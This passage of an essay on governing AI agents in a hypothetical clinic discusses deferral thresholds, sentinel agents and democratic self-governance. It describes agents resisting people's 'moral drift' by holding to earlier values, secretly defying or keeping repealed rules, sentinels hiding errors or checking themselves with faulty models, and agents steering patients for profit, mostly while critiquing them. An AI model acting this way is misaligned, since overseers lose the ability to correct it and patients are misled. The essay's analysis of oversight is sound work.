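The savings can be large. For example, an agent might handle 1,000 messages, 800 clear and 200 ambiguous, with a 2% chance of error on each clear message and a 20% chance on each ambiguous one.

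| Policy | Cost of clear messages | Cost of ambiguous messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1,600 | 4,000 | 5,600 |
| Always ask | 6,400 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Ask when the chance of error is above 8% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

The rule works only if the agent accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong. If it estimates a 6% chance of error on the ambiguous messages when the true figure is 20%, it will never ask. The total will then be 5,600, the same as with no rule, and the staff may be less watchful because they think the rule is working.

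Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct. The agent still rates the ambiguous messages as riskier than the clear ones, so the clinic could compare the agent's estimates with its actual errors and lower the threshold to 4%, which would bring the total back to 3,200. But if the agent estimates 2% for every message, any threshold would make it ask about all of them or none. The message from the patient whose chest felt "a bit odd" may well be such a case, since the triage agent might have rated it as no riskier than a clearly routine one. Confidence scores were also a poor guide in Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments. The clinic should therefore regularly check a sample of the cases in which its agent reported high confidence.

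The estimate of the nurse's error rate can also mislead. She may be wrong about 3% of messages overall but 15% of the ambiguous ones, or her error rate may rise to 15% because the agent asks her so often. Asking her would then cost 20, and the clinic would gain nothing by referring the ambiguous messages to her. She might also be blamed when those messages are handled wrongly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a legal scholar's concern that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who is held responsible for failures that no one in that position could realistically prevent.

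*AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that while one action waits for approval, an agent should continue with steps that don't depend on it. This might reduce delays, though not the time the nurse spends on each question. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the point of using an agent.

Somebody also has to set the cost of a wrong rating, which is 100 here. The clinic pays for the nurse's time, while the patient bears most of the harm from an error. If the clinic counted only the trouble of dealing with a complaint, it might set the cost at 20. The threshold would then rise to 28%, and the agent would handle all the ambiguous messages alone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that the organisation using an agent should be able to set such limits according to its own tolerance for risk, but this gives the patient no authority over what the clinic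 chooses.

A deferral rule based on error also doesn't determine who has the right to decide. The scheduling agent might predict with 99% confidence that giving evening slots to commuters would fill more of those slots, but that confidence doesn't show whether doing so is fair. The clinic would need a separate list of decisions that people must always make.

### Is a stable system a good one?

Pirani and colleagues describe their work as a research agenda, without a finished implementation or empirical evidence. They plan to develop formal models, run simulations, add blockchain records and then try the agents in real organisations, and they name healthcare as a possible test case. Other designs are at a similar stage. For example, *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) is a conceptual framework for keeping people in charge when AI agents help them in virtual and augmented reality.

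The lack of an agreed measure of integrity is a more serious gap than the lack of a prototype. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a regulator can control a legal condition only if someone makes it measurable, a channel detects it, a decision rule uses it and an intervention follows. The same seems true of integrity. Pirani and colleagues use "integrity" to cover the quality of information, the coherence of relationships, the stability of structures and consistency with norms, and they call measuring it an open research issue. If a sentinel hid a doctor's mistake from patients, the clinic would stay calm but its information would be less accurate, and without an agreed measure nobody could say whether its integrity had risen or fallen.

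Stability can also preserve an injustice. A clinic whose receptionist always gives her friends the best appointments may run smoothly for years. Part of Pirani and colleagues' design was inspired by active inference, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that describes intelligence as reducing uncertainty to stay in a viable state. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify which outcomes are ethical. Keeping the clinic within limits has the same weakness unless the people affected have some say in the limits.

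*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulated how human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict might affect one another. With moderate governance, people and AI both did well, and the system scored 0.99 on an index of coexistence. It scored 0.32 without governance, when AI came to dominate, and 0.35 with excessive governance, which prevented domination but held AI back. The ungoverned system seemed to recover quickly from shocks only because it returned to a poor state with a great deal of conflict, so a sentinel that measured only the speed of recovery would have missed the problem.

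Chakraborty also tried 1,225 combinations of starting levels for AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7% in a state that brought little benefit. The percentages depend on the range of starting points, and Chakraborty did not estimate the model's numbers from real societies, so they are not forecasts. The index counts AI development as a benefit, so a society that deliberately restrained AI would score badly partly because of how the index is defined.

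### Moral peers and unguarded guards

Pirani and colleagues say that judo agents would not override people's moral judgement, but must keep enough independence to counter people's harmful requests and "moral drift". They also say that people and agents should be "moral peers". It is hard to see how an agent could counter people's requests as their moral peer without overriding their moral judgement.

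Refusing a harmful request is easier to defend than resisting moral drift. If the manager tells the letter agent to blame a patient for the clinic's own mistake, the agent should refuse, as a decent employee would, and refusing doesn't take over anyone's authority. Moral drift is a gradual change in what people value, and an agent can resist it only by holding on to an earlier standard. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. An agent built to their standards might have treated the later move towards honesty as drift. If people have authority over a system's goals, they must be able to change those goals even when the agent's values fit the old ones better.

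One workable limit would let an agent openly refuse an instruction and report the matter to a person named in advance, but not secretly do something else or keep following a rule that people have repealed. This gives the agent less standing than a peer, which seems right. Pitt and colleagues argue that human values take priority as long as AI systems are not persons. They add that terminating a member for breaking the rules would not affect an AI system as it would a person.

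Someone also has to notice when a sentinel is faulty. Pirani and colleagues expect the agents to monitor their own models of the world, following a branch of cybernetics that treats the regulator as part of the system it regulates. But an agent that uses a faulty model to check itself may find nothing wrong. They also propose recording changes in the agents' trust on a blockchain, a shared record that is very difficult for any one party to alter unnoticed. This would help an investigator establish what the agents had recorded, but not whether it was true. Adding more sentinels to watch the sentinels wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to notice when the new ones were faulty.

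Schneier wants governments to require companies to make AI trustworthy. Pirani and colleagues draw on his work but hope that building integrity into agents will reduce the need for outside requirements. That need seems greater for the sentinels, because staff would rely on them to find everyone else's faults. An outsider could test the sentinel by planting faults in the clinic's schedule and checking whether it reported them.

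### Letting members make the rules

Pitt and colleagues start by asking who has power. They define a self-governing system as a group of independent members, human or artificial, who pursue individual and shared interests under rules they have agreed on and can change. They list eight things the rules must provide for the system to last. The clinic examples are hypothetical.

| What the rules must provide | How it might work in the clinic |
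|---|---|
| Terms for joining and leaving | Staff and registered patients are members and know what the rules expect of them |
| Procedures for the system's ordinary work | The rules set out how a message becomes an appointment |
| A way to change the rules while the system is running | Members can change how the agent ranks patients without waiting for a new contract |
| Ways to pool knowledge and act together | Receptionists, nurses and patients compare what they know before they vote |
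| Trustworthy people and methods for recording knowledge | A named person keeps the current rules and the reasons for them |
| Reliable monitoring, settlement of disputes and a right of appeal | Nobody can deny what the log shows, and anyone penalised can appeal |
| Limits on what members may decide, and rights | No vote can abolish appeals |
| A stated form of government and relations with outside authorities | An elected council runs the system and answers to the health regulator |

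Pitt and colleagues think these rules sometimes need to be broken. A receptionist who books a frightened patient out of turn may show the members that their ranking rule is missing something. Software that made the rule impossible to break would keep them from learning this, and a sentinel might treat the receptionist's kindness as a fault to correct.

Members must also give informed, meaningful and revocable consent. They should understand what they are joining, take an active part in it and benefit from it, and be able to leave. This standard is hard for a clinic to meet, because a patient who lives an hour from the next doctor can't really withdraw, and a receptionist can withdraw only by giving up her wages. The clinic could make consent more revocable by letting patients book with a person instead of the agent, without a longer wait. For people who cannot leave, the rights to appeal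 and to change the rules matter more than the right to leave.

Consent can also mean little if software chooses what people vote on. Pitt and colleagues describe a pattern in which a computer sets the options and people can only choose between them. If the scheduling agent offered the members three ranking rules that all favoured full schedules, they could vote freely and still not govern the clinic. AI may also weaken discussion. Pitt and colleagues note that students now use language models to write to professors, who use language models to summarise the messages, and they think this increases the distance between people. If patients' agents wrote the objections in a consultation and the clinic's agent summarised them, patients and staff might have very little contact.

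### The danger of rule by a few

In 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that every organisation, however democratic at first, tends to fall under the control of a few people who run it in their own interest. Pitt and colleagues treat this "iron law of oligarchy" as a danger to resist, not an inevitable outcome. They cite a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. The study showed that a privileged minority could come to dominate decisions because they had the education, time, energy and contacts to deal with complicated procedures.

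The same could easily happen in the clinic. If 60 of its 6,000 patients voted on the ranking rule, 31 people could decide who waits. They would probably include more retired professionals than parents with two jobs. The clinic could instead choose a patients' council by lot, pay its members for their time and replace them every year. Such a council would be more representative, but its members would know less about the agents and might depend more on the manager or supplier to explain them.

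Every extra vote also takes time from something else. Pitt and colleagues write that a system has to weigh equal participation against other things, including the attention people must give to governing. In an emergency, members might need to hand power to one person, so the rules must also set when that person has to give it back.

Letting members change any rule creates its own problems. Pitt and colleagues note that unrestricted changes tend to produce contradictory or incomplete rules, and a majority could use them to harm a minority. Rights that no vote can remove offer some protection, but someone has to choose those rights at the start. Membership has a similar problem, because the first people to call themselves members decide who else can join. If the staff founded the clinic's system without the patients, they could set the terms on which patients had a vote.

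Self-governance has better evidence behind it than judo agents, but most of that evidence comes from groups without AI agents. Pitt and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom's research on communities whose self-governing institutions lasted for generations. These communities did not include software that could process every member's request in seconds. Pitt and colleagues concede that the effects of people and AI making and applying rules together are poorly understood, and they urge caution in building such systems.

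### Democratic institutions for AI agents

In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) propose applying democratic principles more directly to the agents. They argue that some algorithms are institutions, because they set the rules by which people interact and influence who gets what, a case they had made earlier about systems that recommend content. They now argue that AI agents are both institutions and actors. The clinic's scheduling agent, for instance, in practice sets the rules for how staff get their days off, and can change those rules while it grants or refuses each request.

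Almeida and colleagues object to the usual remedy of building more algorithms to identify, license and monitor agents, because they think each added layer leaves people less room to act. They want people to set the agents' objectives and record them explicitly, so that responsibility for a delegated action can be traced to a person. They also want people to lead audits, and they want authority spread across many centres, with local experiments that people document and supervise. Their example is GovAI, an Australian government platform where public employees can develop and test AI tools in controlled settings, but they give no results from it.

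Recording an agent's objectives would take little effort and would be useful in the clinic. If patients or an auditor could read the record, an objective such as "fill quiet hours, for which the clinic pays a bonus" would reveal a motive that patients cannot otherwise see. But an agent's behaviour may not match its recorded objective. For example, an agent whose recorded objective is to see urgent patients first could still learn to favour people who describe their symptoms fluently.

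The warning about layers of software also applies to the sentinels, which are algorithms that govern other algorithms. But taken strictly, it would rule out checks that work. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, automated review blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Almeida and colleagues themselves say that manual checks cannot keep up with machines, and they accept automated systems that improve accountability. It seems sensible to let software do much of the checking while people decide what it checks for, test whether it works and can switch it off.

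### Both designs in the clinic

Judo agents and self-governance would protect the clinic against different problems:

| Problem | With judo agents | With self-governance |
|---|---|---|
| The triage agent marks a serious message as routine | It asks a nurse if it recognises its own doubt | The patient can appeal if she learns what happened |
| The clinic pays the supplier to fill quiet hours | A sentinel may see nothing wrong, because the schedule remains stable | Members can ban the bonus if they know about it |
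| The manager stops changing schedules | A sentinel can warn her | Members can make her explain the ranking rule every year |
| Most members neglect patients who rarely complain | A sentinel may object, but it is unclear on whose authority | Rights that no vote can remove protect these patients, if the founders included them |

Judo agents would mainly protect systemic trust, by catching faults before they spread. They would act quickly, without depending on patients to complain. Self-governance would mainly protect human sovereignty, and could also give the receptionist the binding appeal she lacks. But it would be slow, so it would do little for a patient whose chest pain needed attention the same day. Both designs would protect relational integrity least. An agent can state its uncertainty honestly and still steer patients towards whatever makes the clinic money, unless members have forbidden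 this and someone checks.

The clinic could combine the two. Its members would decide how much weight to give a missed illness compared with a nurse's time, and which decisions should always go to a person. The agents would apply the resulting thresholds to each message. A sentinel could pause an agent and call a member of staff, but could not change the rules. The members would appoint an outsider to test the sentinel and see the results before voting on whether to keep it.

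Even with this combination, the supplier could change the agent in its next update. The members would need a contract that let them see each change in advance and keep the old version if they rejected the new one. One small clinic is unlikely to win such terms, but several hundred clinics bargaining together might.
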